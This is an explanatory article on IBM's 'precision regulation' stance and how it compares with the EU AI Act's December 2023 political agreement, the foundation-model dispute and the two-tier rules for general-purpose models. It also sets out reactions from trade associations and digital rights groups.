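# IBM's welcome for the EU AI Act political agreement of December 2023

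## What IBM meant by precision regulation before the deal

On the night of 8 to 9 December 2023, negotiators for the European Parliament and EU member governments reached a political agreement on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. IBM backed the deal, saying its risk-based structure matched the "precision regulation" the company had called for since 2020.

IBM uses "precision regulation" to mean rules that target particular uses of AI and get stricter as the risk of those uses rises. It is less clear what IBM committed itself to by using the phrase, because it made rather different requests under that name in Brussels and in Washington.

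### How the EU made the law

The Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* describes the steps by which most EU laws are made. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a text. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each examine and may amend it. The Council can also adopt a "general approach", which gives Parliament an idea of the governments' political position. The proposal becomes law only if both institutions adopt the same text.

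To agree on a law, the European Parliament and the Council usually send negotiators to trilogues, closed meetings in which the Commission also takes part. The EU treaties do not mention these meetings. They began informally in the early 1990s, and Parliament has since written rules on how its negotiators must conduct the talks and keep their colleagues informed (Del Monte, 2025, *Understanding trilogue*). The final trilogue on the AI Act took 37 hours, by EU commissioner Thierry Breton's count (2023, *The European AI Act is here!*). It produced a deal on substance, which Parliament and the Council still had to approve formally.

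The European Commission announced the proposal under negotiation on 21 April 2021, in *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021). The proposal sorted AI systems into four tiers by the harm they could do. It would ban systems with unacceptable risks, such as "social scoring", in which governments rate citizens by their conduct (eucrim, *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*). High-risk systems, such as those in critical infrastructure, would face strict obligations before they could go on the market. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, would have to meet minimum transparency requirements. The proposal left the lowest tier, which included spam filters, alone (Pingen, 2021).

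### The 2020 paper

Fifteen months before that proposal, IBM published *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, a short policy paper by Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc. They co-directed the IBM Policy Lab, which the company launched at the World Economic Forum, according to IBM's *Policy Lab Launches in Davos*. Leclerc led IBM's EU affairs team and had joined the company in 2015 from Digitaleurope, a technology trade association. Hagemann worked in Washington and had written on "soft law", governance through standards and guidance instead of binding rules.

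The European Commission was already moving toward a similar approach. Brody and Carville (2020) reported in *The next frontier in tech policy* that a draft of the Commission's coming white paper would aim new rules at "high-risk sectors" such as health care and transport. They also reported that IBM had advised a European expert committee, which recommended avoiding unnecessarily prescriptive rules. The similarity between IBM's scheme and the later AI Act is poor evidence that the EU borrowed from IBM, because both came out of a discussion in which the company had taken part.

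Chris Padilla, IBM's vice president for government affairs, was open about one of the company's motives. He told Brody and Carville that if companies refused all rules or just waited, governments would react to some future incident with "more of a prescriptive, top-down regulation". He added that complying with standards could become a selling point and might lower a company's legal liability.

Hagemann and Leclerc based their framework on three principles. Accountability should match the risk of the application and the organisation's role in it. Transparency means explaining where and how a company uses AI and why the system reaches its results. Fairness and security require testing for bias before deployment and, where appropriate, again during use.

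Five demands on companies follow from these pillars:

1. Name a lead AI ethics official, who answers for internal guidance and compliance.
2. Assess every system for its potential for harm, and assess the riskier ones in depth. For high-risk uses, the company should document the assessment in a form that others can audit and keep it for a minimum period.
3. Disclose the purpose of the system to consumers and businesses, without having to reveal source code or trade secrets.
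4. Be able to explain any decision or recommendation with significant implications for a person, which means keeping audit trails for input and training data.
5. Test for bias, robustness and security, both before sale and after the system is in operation.

The initial assessment determines how heavily these demands weigh on a company. The paper bases it on three factors: the intended use, the level of automation (including how far humans remain involved) and whether the end user relies substantially on the system. Software that rejects job applicants without human review would rank high on all three, while a program that proposes meeting times would not. The paper does not include the size or general ability of the underlying model among the factors. This mattered little in 2020, but it foreshadowed IBM's position in the 2023 dispute over foundation models, the large models that companies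 can adapt to many tasks.

Duties also vary with an organisation's role. The paper's "providers" contribute research, tools and programming interfaces, while its "owners" train, control or operate the models used commercially. One company can be both. Hagemann and Leclerc wanted responsibility to fall on whoever is better able to prevent the harm. Owners, for instance, would have to keep their use of a system in line with anti-discrimination law and, in many cases, keep monitoring the model after release.

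The paper's vocabulary can mislead readers who know the AI Act. Under the Act, a "provider" is the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. A firm that uses IBM's tools to train a hiring system and then sells it is a provider under the Act, but the 2020 paper calls it an "owner".

Much of the regulation IBM proposed was voluntary. On bias testing, Hagemann and Leclerc argued that governments could encourage good practice without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements", by relying on agreed definitions, best practices and global standards. They wanted governments to have standards bodies, such as CENELEC in Europe and NIST in the United States, bring the interested parties together, and to reward companies that voluntarily sought certification. One possible reward was a liability safe harbour, which gives a company some legal protection if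 it certifies that it follows recognised standards. If those standards are weak, the company still gains protection, and people harmed by its system lose a remedy.

As evidence of public support, the paper cites figures showing that 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred precision regulation of technology, while under 10% in either region preferred "broad regulation". The figures come from *Technology Regulation, Climate Change, and AI* (2020), a survey that Morning Consult ran for IBM between 8 and 13 January 2020, with 3,259 responses from the United States and six European countries. The question described precision regulation as an approach that "carefully targets policy to address harmful uses of technology" and broad regulation as one that "bans the use of the entire technology". Another 31% of Americans and 21% of Europeans said they did not know. The survey did not offer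 the option of strict general duties short of a ban, which is what most critics of light regulation want, so it provides almost no evidence of how the public would have judged IBM's plan against a tougher law.

In the same poll, Morning Consult also found that 60% of Americans and 70% of Europeans supported regulating AI. Nearly three in four Europeans and two-thirds of Americans backed regulations such as risk assessments and bias testing before deployment. The IBM paper quotes the latter finding but recommends on the same page that bias testing proceed without new AI-specific requirements.

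### The 2021 submission on the draft Act

In its submission on the Commission's draft, IBM endorsed the risk-based approach and repeated its view that the law should regulate "high-risk use cases, not the AI technology itself". It supported the bans in Article 5 and the duty in Article 52 to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. It opposed the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance and racial profiling, and noted that it had already announced its exit from general-purpose facial recognition software. Bans in that area would therefore have had little effect on its business.

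IBM objected that the definition of an AI system was so wide that it could cover ordinary software such as a GPS system, and proposed limiting it to software whose outputs the developer cannot fully predict. It also wanted the definition to exclude general-purpose tools that customers use as building blocks, and gave its own Watson Studio, a workspace for data science, as an example.

IBM's objection to the high-risk list concerned employment. IBM read the draft as putting all human-resources applications in the high-risk tier, and asked the Commission to separate them by use. This follows from the 2020 paper, where risk depends on what a system does and how far people rely on it. IBM did not say which human-resources uses should be removed. IBM's own criteria strongly support keeping recruitment on the list, since a rejected applicant suffers a serious harm and may never learn the reason.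 The European Commission's *AI Act* still gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

The division of duties affected IBM's business most directly. The company wrote that many of its products are general-purpose tools and programming interfaces that customers use to build AI systems on their own data. The draft already leaned towards making the customer responsible if it turned such a tool into a high-risk system, while the toolmaker would cooperate. IBM asked for this in explicit terms. It wanted anyone who trained or modified a system so that it became high-risk to count as the system's provider, and it wanted suppliers of software tools, components, "pre-trained models and data" to be excluded from that definition.

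There is a sound argument for this allocation, because a toolmaker often cannot know whether a customer will use its tool to sort invoices or job applicants, and the customer chooses the data and the purpose. But the customer may be unable to test for or repair a defect inherited from a pre-trained model. In 2020 IBM had written that all organisations involved in developing AI share some responsibility for fairness and security. The amendment would have exempted one large group of these organisations, including IBM, from the full provider duties and left them with a duty to cooperate.

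IBM also called it impossible to guarantee data "free of errors", or to ensure that a user would "fully understand" a system, and proposed measuring compliance against industry standards. It wanted the Commission to write its own technical specifications only after the standards bodies had produced inadequate standards. It asked the EU to remove the authorities' power to demand source code, which it considered a threat to trade secrets and unnecessary for supervision. It believed the Act should allow more than 24 months before its rules applied, so that notified bodies (the organisations that check products against EU law) could hire and train staff and harmonised standards would be available.

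### Precision regulation before the US Senate

By 2023 Christina Montgomery, IBM's vice president and chief privacy and trust officer, was the policy's main public representative. She ran the company's global privacy programme, had earlier been secretary to its board of directors, and co-chaired its AI Ethics Board, an internal body that reviews uses of AI. She also sat on the committee that advises the US president on AI. On 16 May 2023 she testified before a Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry.

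In her written statement to Congress, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, Montgomery (2023) compared AI to a wrench. A wrench can help assemble a desk or an airplane, and the rules for each product depend on its use. She asked for different rules for different risks, a clear definition of high-risk uses, disclosure to consumers, and impact assessments for the riskier applications. ChatGPT had been public for less than six months, and some people were calling for rules on generative AI itself. Montgomery called this "a serious error" and also rejected a six-month pause in development.

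Montgomery also wanted the law to make AI developers disclose technical information about how they built a model, how it performs and what data they trained it on. As worded, that duty goes beyond regulating how AI is used, because it applies to the model itself, whatever anyone later does with it. The 2020 paper had called mainly for disclosure of a system's purpose.

Altman proposed a different trigger for regulation. He asked for a new agency that would license work on models above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Pressed on where to draw the line, he said computing power would be the easiest measure, but he would prefer to define abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. The developer of such a model would need a licence before anyone had chosen a use for it. Marcus also favoured a new agency, along with a safety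 review before wide release, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration's.

Montgomery disagreed on the agency. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country should have one for AI, she answered "I don't think so", and on licences she said only that some tools might "potentially" need them. Axios (2023) identified licensing as the point on which the two companies clearly disagreed. Later in the hearing, she argued against a new agency on the grounds that existing regulators could already act in their own fields and that waiting for a new body would delay action on present harms. Senator Christopher Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and many of the necessary powers. When Senator Cory Booker later asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialised, nimble agency, she said "Oh, absolutely", so her opposition was evidently softer than her exchange with Graham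 suggested.

Seven months before the deal in Brussels, Coons asked whether the EU's direction was the right one. Montgomery replied that the conception of the AI Act was "very consistent" with precision regulation. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that precision regulation would be enough, because the same AI tool can write a joke or produce material for election fraud. Hendrix records no answer from Montgomery to this.

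The objection concerns the basis of IBM's approach, which is to regulate how AI is used. Such rules work best when an identifiable company chooses the use and a regulator can hold it to account, as with the banks and employers that buy from IBM, and less well when a developer offers one model to millions of strangers. Licensing would regulate that developer directly, but it would also bring a problem that Marcus himself named at the hearing, rules so burdensome that only the largest companies can meet them.

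Three weeks later, Montgomery answered the senators' follow-up questions in writing and added terms to the American version of precision regulation that were not in the opening statement. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) asked for federal rules that would override state laws on the same concerns. IBM had made a related complaint in Brussels because it feared that separate national authorities with no single point of contact would undermine a common European regime. Montgomery also saw no need for a new liability framework, because courts could mostly work through liability questions under existing common law.

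In a written answer, Montgomery clearly opposed letting injured people sue under the new rules. She wrote that enforcement should come through agencies with technical expertise "rather than through a private right of action". Her position had been less clear at the hearing, where Senator Richard Blumenthal suggested that IBM's support for a duty of care fitted the idea of such a right. She replied, "No, that's exactly right," but may have been agreeing only about the duty of care.

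## The December 2023 agreement and IBM's response

When negotiators reached their deal, nobody outside the talks could read the text. The law firm Covington based its summary on press releases and a question-and-answer page from the Commission, and warned that technical meetings still had details to settle. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* separated the settled points from those agreed only in principle. Fritz-Ulli Pieper, an IT lawyer at Taylor Wessing, said in a round-up by Reuters (2023) that no one knew what the final wording would be. Companies and lobby groups that reacted that weekend were therefore judging summaries. The member states' ambassadors approved a full text only on 2 February 2024.

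### The terms on uses of AI

The deal kept the risk tiers of the 2021 proposal. In its press release, reposted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2023), the Council stated the principle as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules", which could also serve as a short definition of precision regulation. Most AI systems would fall into the lowest tier, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*.

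The agreement banned social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, the use of biometric data to sort people by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #29* also lists predictive policing aimed at individuals among the bans. The agreement did not completely ban police use of live facial recognition. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who worked on the Act in Parliament, told Reuters that member states had resisted a complete ban. Meyer's *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act* (2023) reports that European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, complained that the EU was legalising the practice for the first time, though only for purposes such as finding suspects and preventing terror attacks.

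The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. ASIS International's *EU Reaches Deal for Comprehensive AI Rules* listed the fields covered, including medical devices, recruitment and worker management, education, credit and insurance, critical infrastructure, policing and the courts. To sell such a system, a company must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and run quality and risk management systems. Public bodies and private operators of public services must also assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights. People gained the right to complain about AI systems and to receive an explanation when a decision shaped by a high-risk system affects their rights.

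The negotiators also agreed to let a developer show that its particular system does not pose a high risk. The 2021 proposal would have treated any system with a listed use as high-risk. Article 6(3) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a person's assessment. Systems that profile people never qualify. Since developers make this judgment about their own products, the exemption is probably one of the "opt-outs for developers" that Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now criticised in the Reuters round-up.

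Covington reported three levels of fines:

- up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover for banned practices;
- up to €15 million or 3% for breaches of other obligations;
- up to €7.5 million or 1.5% for supplying incorrect information.

The maximum fine is either a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher. At each level of fine, the percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so it would apply to IBM. On IBM's 2023 revenue of about $62 billion, the maximum would be roughly $4.3 billion for a banned practice and $1.9 billion for failing to meet the duties on a high-risk system.

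Most of the rules were to apply two years after the Act entered into force, and the bans after six months. In 2021, IBM had asked for a transition period of more than 24 months. The Commission planned an AI Pact, under which developers could promise to meet the main obligations before they took effect.

### IBM's statements on the Act

No IBM statement from December 2023 about the agreement has been found, so the evidence that the company welcomed the Act comes from what it published in 2024 and later.

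The best-known statement is IBM's *Media Alert* (2024), a press release of 13 March 2024, the day Parliament voted to adopt the Act. In it Montgomery said, "I commend the EU for its leadership in passing comprehensive, smart AI legislation." She added that the risk-based approach aligned with IBM's "commitment to ethical AI practices", and offered clients help with compliance, including IBM's compliance product, watsonx.governance. IT-Online quoted her calling the Act's passage "monumental". Within hours of the vote, she appeared with Emma Redmond, a privacy lawyer at OpenAI, at an online event held by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

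In the release, Montgomery praised the Act's general design. IBM also commended the framework for transparency, accountability and human oversight, and noted that "important work" remained on implementation. The release does not mention the Act's bans, fines, conformity assessment or rules for general-purpose models.

It also does not contain the phrase "precision regulation", and neither does IBM's *The EU AI Act Is About to Hit the Books*, where Montgomery and Leclerc wrote in May 2024 that the company had welcomed the Act. Montgomery had explicitly claimed that the bill matched precision regulation when she appeared before the Senate in May 2023, before the negotiators had settled it.

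IBM's German office gave more detailed reasons in an undated position paper on Germany's competitiveness, *Deutschlands Wettbewerbsfähigkeit bei KI sichern*. The office welcomed the risk-based approach, the recognition of different roles along the AI value chain, a definition of AI modelled on the OECD's, and the Act's treatment of open source. The points about roles and the definition correspond to complaints IBM made in 2021. The paper also contains the slogan "Regulate AI risks, not AI algorithms", which describes precision regulation without using the term.

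Ana Paula Assis, IBM's chair for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, called the framework "appropriate" in Kaye's *Roadmap to AI compliance now a top priority*, an article apparently from 2024. She did not expect the risk-based approach to cause significant compliance problems, but thought less regulated sectors and human-resources departments might need new procedures or extra training.

### One model, two uses

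To test how well the Act fits IBM's scheme, suppose a company uses a language model to summarise its meetings and later uses the same model to rank job applicants from their CVs.

The meeting summaries score low on the 2020 paper's three factors (use, automation and reliance), since mistakes usually do little harm and people who attended can correct them. Ranking applicants scores higher on use because it affects someone's livelihood, but automation and reliance depend on how the recruiter works. A recruiter who reads all 400 applications and then glances at the ranking relies on it very little, while one who opens only the top 20 is in practice using it to reject the other 380 people.

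The AI Act ranks the two uses in the same order. Recruitment is on its high-risk list and summarising meetings is not, though transparency rules for AI-generated content may apply to the summaries. The exemption would not apply to the recruitment system, because ranking people on their suitability for a job is a form of profiling. The system stays high-risk even if the recruiter reads every application.

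IBM's claim of a match is well supported on classification. The model is the same in both cases, and the tier depends on the use. Assis made the same distinction when she listed recruitment as high-risk but said generative AI itself was not.

The two schemes differ in who makes the judgment and how much discretion it allows. IBM's factors have the advantage of reflecting what actually happens in an office, but the company that wants to use the tool does the scoring, and an outsider can hardly see how much a recruiter relies on a ranking. The Act's list is cruder but easier to enforce. Its exemption brings it closer to IBM's method, since a program that merely converts CVs into a common format could be exempt from the high-risk tier. This partly meets IBM's 2021 request to separate human-resources applications by use.

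The meeting tool can also change tiers even if its model stays the same. If managers start using the summaries to evaluate staff, it becomes a worker-management tool, which is on the high-risk list. If the company adds a feature that infers employees' emotions from their voices, that feature falls under the ban on emotion recognition at work. Under the 2020 paper, the feature would need a deeper assessment, but the paper's five demands include no outright ban. IBM endorsed the draft Act's bans a year later.

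Under the Act as adopted, a company that turns a general tool into a high-risk system takes on the duties of a provider. An employer that repurposed its meeting software to rank applicants, for example, would be responsible for the result, much as IBM had asked in its 2021 submission. The developer of the underlying model has separate duties regardless of what the customer does with it, and IBM's three factors include no equivalent to these.

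### Where the Act went further than IBM's 2020 paper

IBM and the EU could agree that ranking job applicants is risky but disagree about what to do about it. The Act requires much of the same work that IBM's 2020 paper called for, such as in-depth assessment and auditable records. But IBM had relied largely on standards and voluntary certification, while the Act sets AI-specific legal requirements that a system must meet before it can be sold.

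Assis explained that companies could carry out the conformity assessment themselves or choose a third party, so in many cases the developer of a hiring tool will assess its own work. This is similar to the documented internal assessment that IBM proposed, but the Act adds fines of up to 3% of turnover for developers that neglect their obligations. The Act also includes a weaker version of the liability safe harbour that IBM had suggested. Authorities presume that a system which follows the EU's harmonised standards meets the requirements those standards cover, but this does not protect developers from claims by people the system has harmed.

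In IBM's description of the duties, Assis wrote that high-risk uses come with seven essential requirements, including "societal wellbeing" and "diversity and fairness". These are the headings of the voluntary ethics guidelines that the Commission's expert group published in 2019. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are more technical and cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, instructions for use, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A company that prepared from Assis's list could overlook the logs and technical files that a regulator can demand.

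Enforcement may also go further than IBM wanted in the United States. Steffi Lemke, then Germany's consumer protection minister, said in the Reuters round-up that consumer associations would be able to sue over infringements. Six months earlier, Montgomery had opposed a private right of action in her written answers to US senators. An association's lawsuit differs from an individual's claim for damages, but both let people outside government help enforce the law. IBM's March 2024 release does not mention private enforcement.

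By December 2023, IBM had long accepted that the EU would have a binding law. Its 2021 submission asked for amendments to the Act and did not propose replacing it with voluntary standards. The claim that IBM's position matched the Act is therefore more accurate for 2021 than for its 2020 paper, which sorts uses much as the Act does but proposes different means of enforcement.

### The trade associations' reactions

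Most of the industry's lobby groups were less pleased than IBM. Six commented on the deal. IBM was a member of one of them, the software industry association BSA, a year later, when BSA opened a video series about its member companies with *Tech-à-Tech Featuring IBM's Jean-Marc Leclerc* (2024). IBM's membership of the other five at the time of the deal is unconfirmed, and an association's statement would not show what one member thought.

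BSA took no clear side. Matteo Quattrocchi, its regional policy director, told Reuters that the remaining technical details would be "fundamental" to how companies develop and use AI in the EU. The European Tech Alliance supported the agreement. According to MLex's *European Tech Alliance voices support for EU AI Act trilogue agreement* (2023), its secretary general, Victoria de Posson, appreciated the effort to regulate high-risk uses while avoiding "overly burdensome rules".

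The other four argued that the negotiators had abandoned the risk-based approach. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who led DIGITALEUROPE, where Leclerc had worked before IBM, said in *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023) that the association had supported rules "based on the uses of AI, not the technology itself". IBM had used almost the same words in its 2021 submission. In her view, the late attempt to regulate foundation models reversed that approach. DIGITALEUROPE also warned that compliance would cost a company of 50 people around €300,000. That figure came from a study supporting the Commission's original impact assessment, so it is of little use for judging the cost of what the negotiators added in December.

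The German association Bitkom (2023) called the deal a political showpiece at the expense of the economy and society. Its chief executive, Bernhard Rohleder, objected that the EU would regulate general-purpose models as a technology, regardless of how they were used. Bitkom welcomed codes of practice but complained that they would cover only a small share of the requirements, while the law fixed the rest.

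DOT Europe (2023), another industry group, regretted a "significant departure" from the framework's risk-based nature but gave few details. Its statement is dated 7 December, a day before the deal it describes, which is either an error or a sign that the group wrote the statement in advance.

CCIA Europe's *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023) made a wider range of complaints. The association, whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, welcomed the chance for developers to show that a system is not high-risk. But it claimed the deal would put strict requirements on some low-risk systems "without further justification" and ban others, and that companies and talent might leave Europe as a result. It did not name the low-risk systems, so the first claim is hard to check against the list. Daniel Friedlaender, its European head, said speed had apparently won out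 over quality.

According to Meyer, the European Consumer Organisation, an umbrella body for consumer groups, objected that the deal still let companies use emotion recognition outside the workplace and left virtual assistants "basically unregulated". This objection challenges precision regulation more directly than anything the industry groups said, because a law that imposes duties on listed uses will do little about a product whose harms are spread thinly over many unlisted ones.

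Timing explains part of the contrast between IBM and the four critical associations. They spoke when only summaries were available, and IBM's March statement came after the text was complete. IBM also had a commercial interest in the law, since the press release that praised it also advertised software and consulting for complying with it. But the main complaint from DIGITALEUROPE and Bitkom still applied to the adopted Act, which kept the duties on general-purpose models. Assis mentioned the extra evaluations for the most powerful of these models and still called the framework appropriate.

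## The dispute over foundation models and IBM's part in it

### Models with no single use

The Commission's 2021 proposal assumed that an AI system has a purpose. Kutterer explains in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, such as image classifiers, and expected anyone building a high-risk system to get the necessary information from suppliers, who only had to cooperate.

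Foundation models do not fit this scheme, because the same model can be used to write poems for one customer and screen CVs for another. A law that classifies systems by their use cannot classify a model until somebody chooses a use for it. If lawmakers ignored the model itself, its developer would have almost no duties. Classifying it by its riskiest possible use would mean that a tool used mostly to write poems had to meet the requirements for a hiring system.

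In late 2021, a Council draft under Slovenia's presidency excluded general-purpose AI outright. In 2022, France's presidency extended some of the high-risk duties to it where customers used it for high-risk purposes. On 6 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT came out, the Council adopted a position that kept this idea but left the details to the Commission. The position also let developers avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms.

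### Parliament's text and the November deadlock

Parliament was slower, so it could still react to ChatGPT. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying AI systems as high-risk if they write complex texts without human oversight. Axel Voss, a conservative member, replied that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all", according to *Byte by byte* (2023), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory's critical account of the lobbying.

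The text Parliament adopted on 14 June dropped the proposal. Its new Article 28b placed duties on developers of foundation models that would apply before any customer had chosen a use for the model. Inside Privacy (2023) called this perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. Developers would have to address reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and show the authorities that they had done so. Developers of generative models would also have to make clear that content came from an AI system and publish a summary of the copyrighted data used in training.

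The largest companies wanted narrower rules. In September, Google asked for rules that covered only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft was more willing to accept duties on the most capable models, but wanted the law to exclude other models and drop its references to independent experts. By October, the negotiators were considering a top tier of "very capable" models that would be subject to outside audits. Google compared this to regulating the details of how a car is made instead of crash-testing it.

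France and Germany also had their own companies to protect. France had high hopes for Mistral AI, a start-up founded that spring, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. At a Council working group meeting on 9 November, some governments opposed any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early (Taylor Wessing, 2023). Agence Europe reported that France and Germany wanted the law to regulate AI systems according to their risk and not regulate the underlying models.

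Later that month France, Germany and Italy proposed an alternative in a joint paper. Developers of foundation models would have to follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, short documents that describe what a model can do and where it fails. Breaking a code would carry no penalty at first. Parliament did not accept this, and Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that another meeting on 27 November made no progress. According to Fortune (2023), by 5 December the disagreement threatened the whole Act, because a failed trilogue might have left too little time to pass it before the 2024 European elections.

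### What IBM said during the dispute

IBM had published its view in May 2023, before Parliament voted, in *A Policymaker's Guide to Foundation Models*. Montgomery, Joshua New of the IBM Policy Lab and Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics, wrote the paper and summarised it in IBM's *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*. They accepted that these models make some old risks worse and bring new ones, such as hallucination, where a model produces false but plausible content. But they held that regulating by risk and context was still the best approach, and that a policy framework should be "appropriately focused on the deployers of AI systems", the organisations that put a system into use.

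The paper made four requests of policymakers:

1. Promote transparency.
2. Use flexible approaches.
3. Distinguish between different kinds of business models.
4. Study emerging risks carefully.

The request for transparency is the easiest to reconcile with what the EU later adopted. A deployer can hardly judge a model without information from its developer, and Montgomery told the Senate much the same that month. The request about business models has a commercial side, because a law that distinguished companies supplying businesses from those serving the general public would probably have favoured IBM over OpenAI. IBM mainly builds models for other companies, and in an October 2023 interview, *IBM CEO: Washington should hold tech firms accountable for AI*, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that this limits its legal risk.

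IBM does not appear to have commented publicly on Article 28b or on the joint paper by France, Germany and Italy. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained position papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to governments, along with a 134-page table of amendments from Meta, but its account does not mention IBM. IBM also did not sign EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, in which six organisations, including GitHub and Hugging Face, asked lawmakers to adapt Article 28b to open-source development. IBM may still have lobbied privately, like much of the industry.

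IBM's general statements from these months all favour regulating how AI is used. On 1 November Nicola Hodson, who ran IBM in the UK and Ireland, noted that the AI Act was entering "a crucial legislative phase". In *Now is the time for global collaboration on AI*, Hodson (2023) asked lawmakers to regulate AI "at the point of risk", meaning where it interacts with people, so that a system that informs credit decisions would face heavier rules than a chatbot that recommends restaurants.

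On 5 December, the day before the final trilogue began, New published a post on open innovation. Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems* quotes its recommendations. New called it unhelpful to regulate "technology rather than its application", because this would constrain open development, and wanted rules on the technology's applications "regardless of whether it is open or closed". The same day, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance with more than 50 other organisations to promote open AI. Its aims included informing policymakers about "precision regulation". The quoted recommendations mention the British and American AI safety institutes but not the AI Act. They still conflict with Article 28b and are close to what France and Germany wanted, but there is no evidence that IBM helped to shape the two governments' position.

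IBM accepted that developers should bear some responsibility. In an undated article carried by IT-Online, Krishna urged the US Congress to hold both creators and deployers of AI accountable, and gave the example of a developer whose financial algorithm promotes fraud. That developer would answer in court after the harm had happened, whereas Article 28b would have required developers to act before release.

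### The two-level compromise

The negotiators settled on binding duties for every general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for roughly what the debate had called a foundation model, and further duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that come from the most advanced capabilities. Kutterer worked from a draft leaked on 7 December, and the Act as adopted kept its structure:

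| Duty | Most general-purpose models | Open-source models without systemic risk | All models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
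| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack | No | No | Yes |

The main test for systemic risk is the amount of computing used in training. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in total. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking into account its size, training data and reach, for example whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can change the threshold as the technology develops.

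To count as open source, a model needs a licence that lets others use, modify and distribute it, and the developer must publish its parameters, the numerical values learned in training. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) described a range of release methods, from models that only the developer can use to ones like Meta's Llama 2, whose parameters anyone can download. In a passage reproduced by The Living Library, it said that open models below the threshold "appear to be exempted" from the Act. This overstated the exemption, because the two copyright-related duties still apply to these models.

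In the compromise, Parliament got legal duties that do not depend on a model's use, while France, Germany and Italy got light duties for most models and a role for codes of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply.

### Where IBM's own model stood

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations needed to train a language model as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to learn from it.

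IBM's technical report on its Granite language models, which it launched in September 2023, gives 13 billion parameters and one trillion training tokens for the first version:

6 × (13 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 7.8 × 10^22 operations

This is about 1/128 of the threshold. A second version, trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, comes to about 2 × 10^23, or about 1/50 of the threshold. The formula is approximate, but even a tenfold error would leave both models well below 10^25. IBM would have had to train a model of this size on about 128 trillion tokens to reach the upper tier.

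The first version might even fall outside the lower tier. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set 10^23 operations as an indicative minimum for a general-purpose model, and the first version is slightly below that figure and the second slightly above it. However, IBM's *What is the Artificial Intelligence Act of the European Union* gives Granite as an example of a model that the Act covers.

Keeping its models small was part of IBM's business strategy. IBM's *A differentiated approach to AI foundation models* says that most developers "obsess" about having the most capable model, and advises business customers to look for the right mix of qualities, including trustworthiness and cost. A company that markets its models this way has less reason to train one near the threshold.

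The open-source exemption had limited relevance to IBM's own models in December 2023, despite the company's campaign for open AI. IBM offered its Granite language models through its commercial watsonx platform and did not begin releasing Granite models openly until 2024. Until then, a Granite model that met the definition of a general-purpose model would have been subject to all four basic duties.

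### Whether rules for models fit a risk-based law

Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that regulating by risk is the right idea but that important provisions of the Act do not follow it. Both tiers of the rules for general-purpose models are open to this criticism. The basic duties apply to every developer "independent of the risk they pose", as Kutterer puts it, so a developer must document a model even if its customers only use it to recommend restaurants. The upper tier depends on the computing power used to train a model, which only loosely indicates what the model can do. Better algorithms can make a smaller model just as capable, and a huge model may do little harm if few people use it.

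IBM's side can also argue that a developer often cannot foresee how customers will use its model. The same argument supported IBM's 2021 proposal on toolmakers.

In April 2023, a group of AI researchers made the opposing case in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023). They argued that some faults come from a model's training data and design and then pass into every product built on it. Companies further down the chain usually cannot examine the training data, so a law aimed only at them would let developers profit from their models without taking responsibility for such faults. The researchers also criticised the disclaimer in the Council's 2022 text, which would have passed the whole burden to customers. More than 50 people and organisations signed the brief, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group whose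 leaders helped write it.

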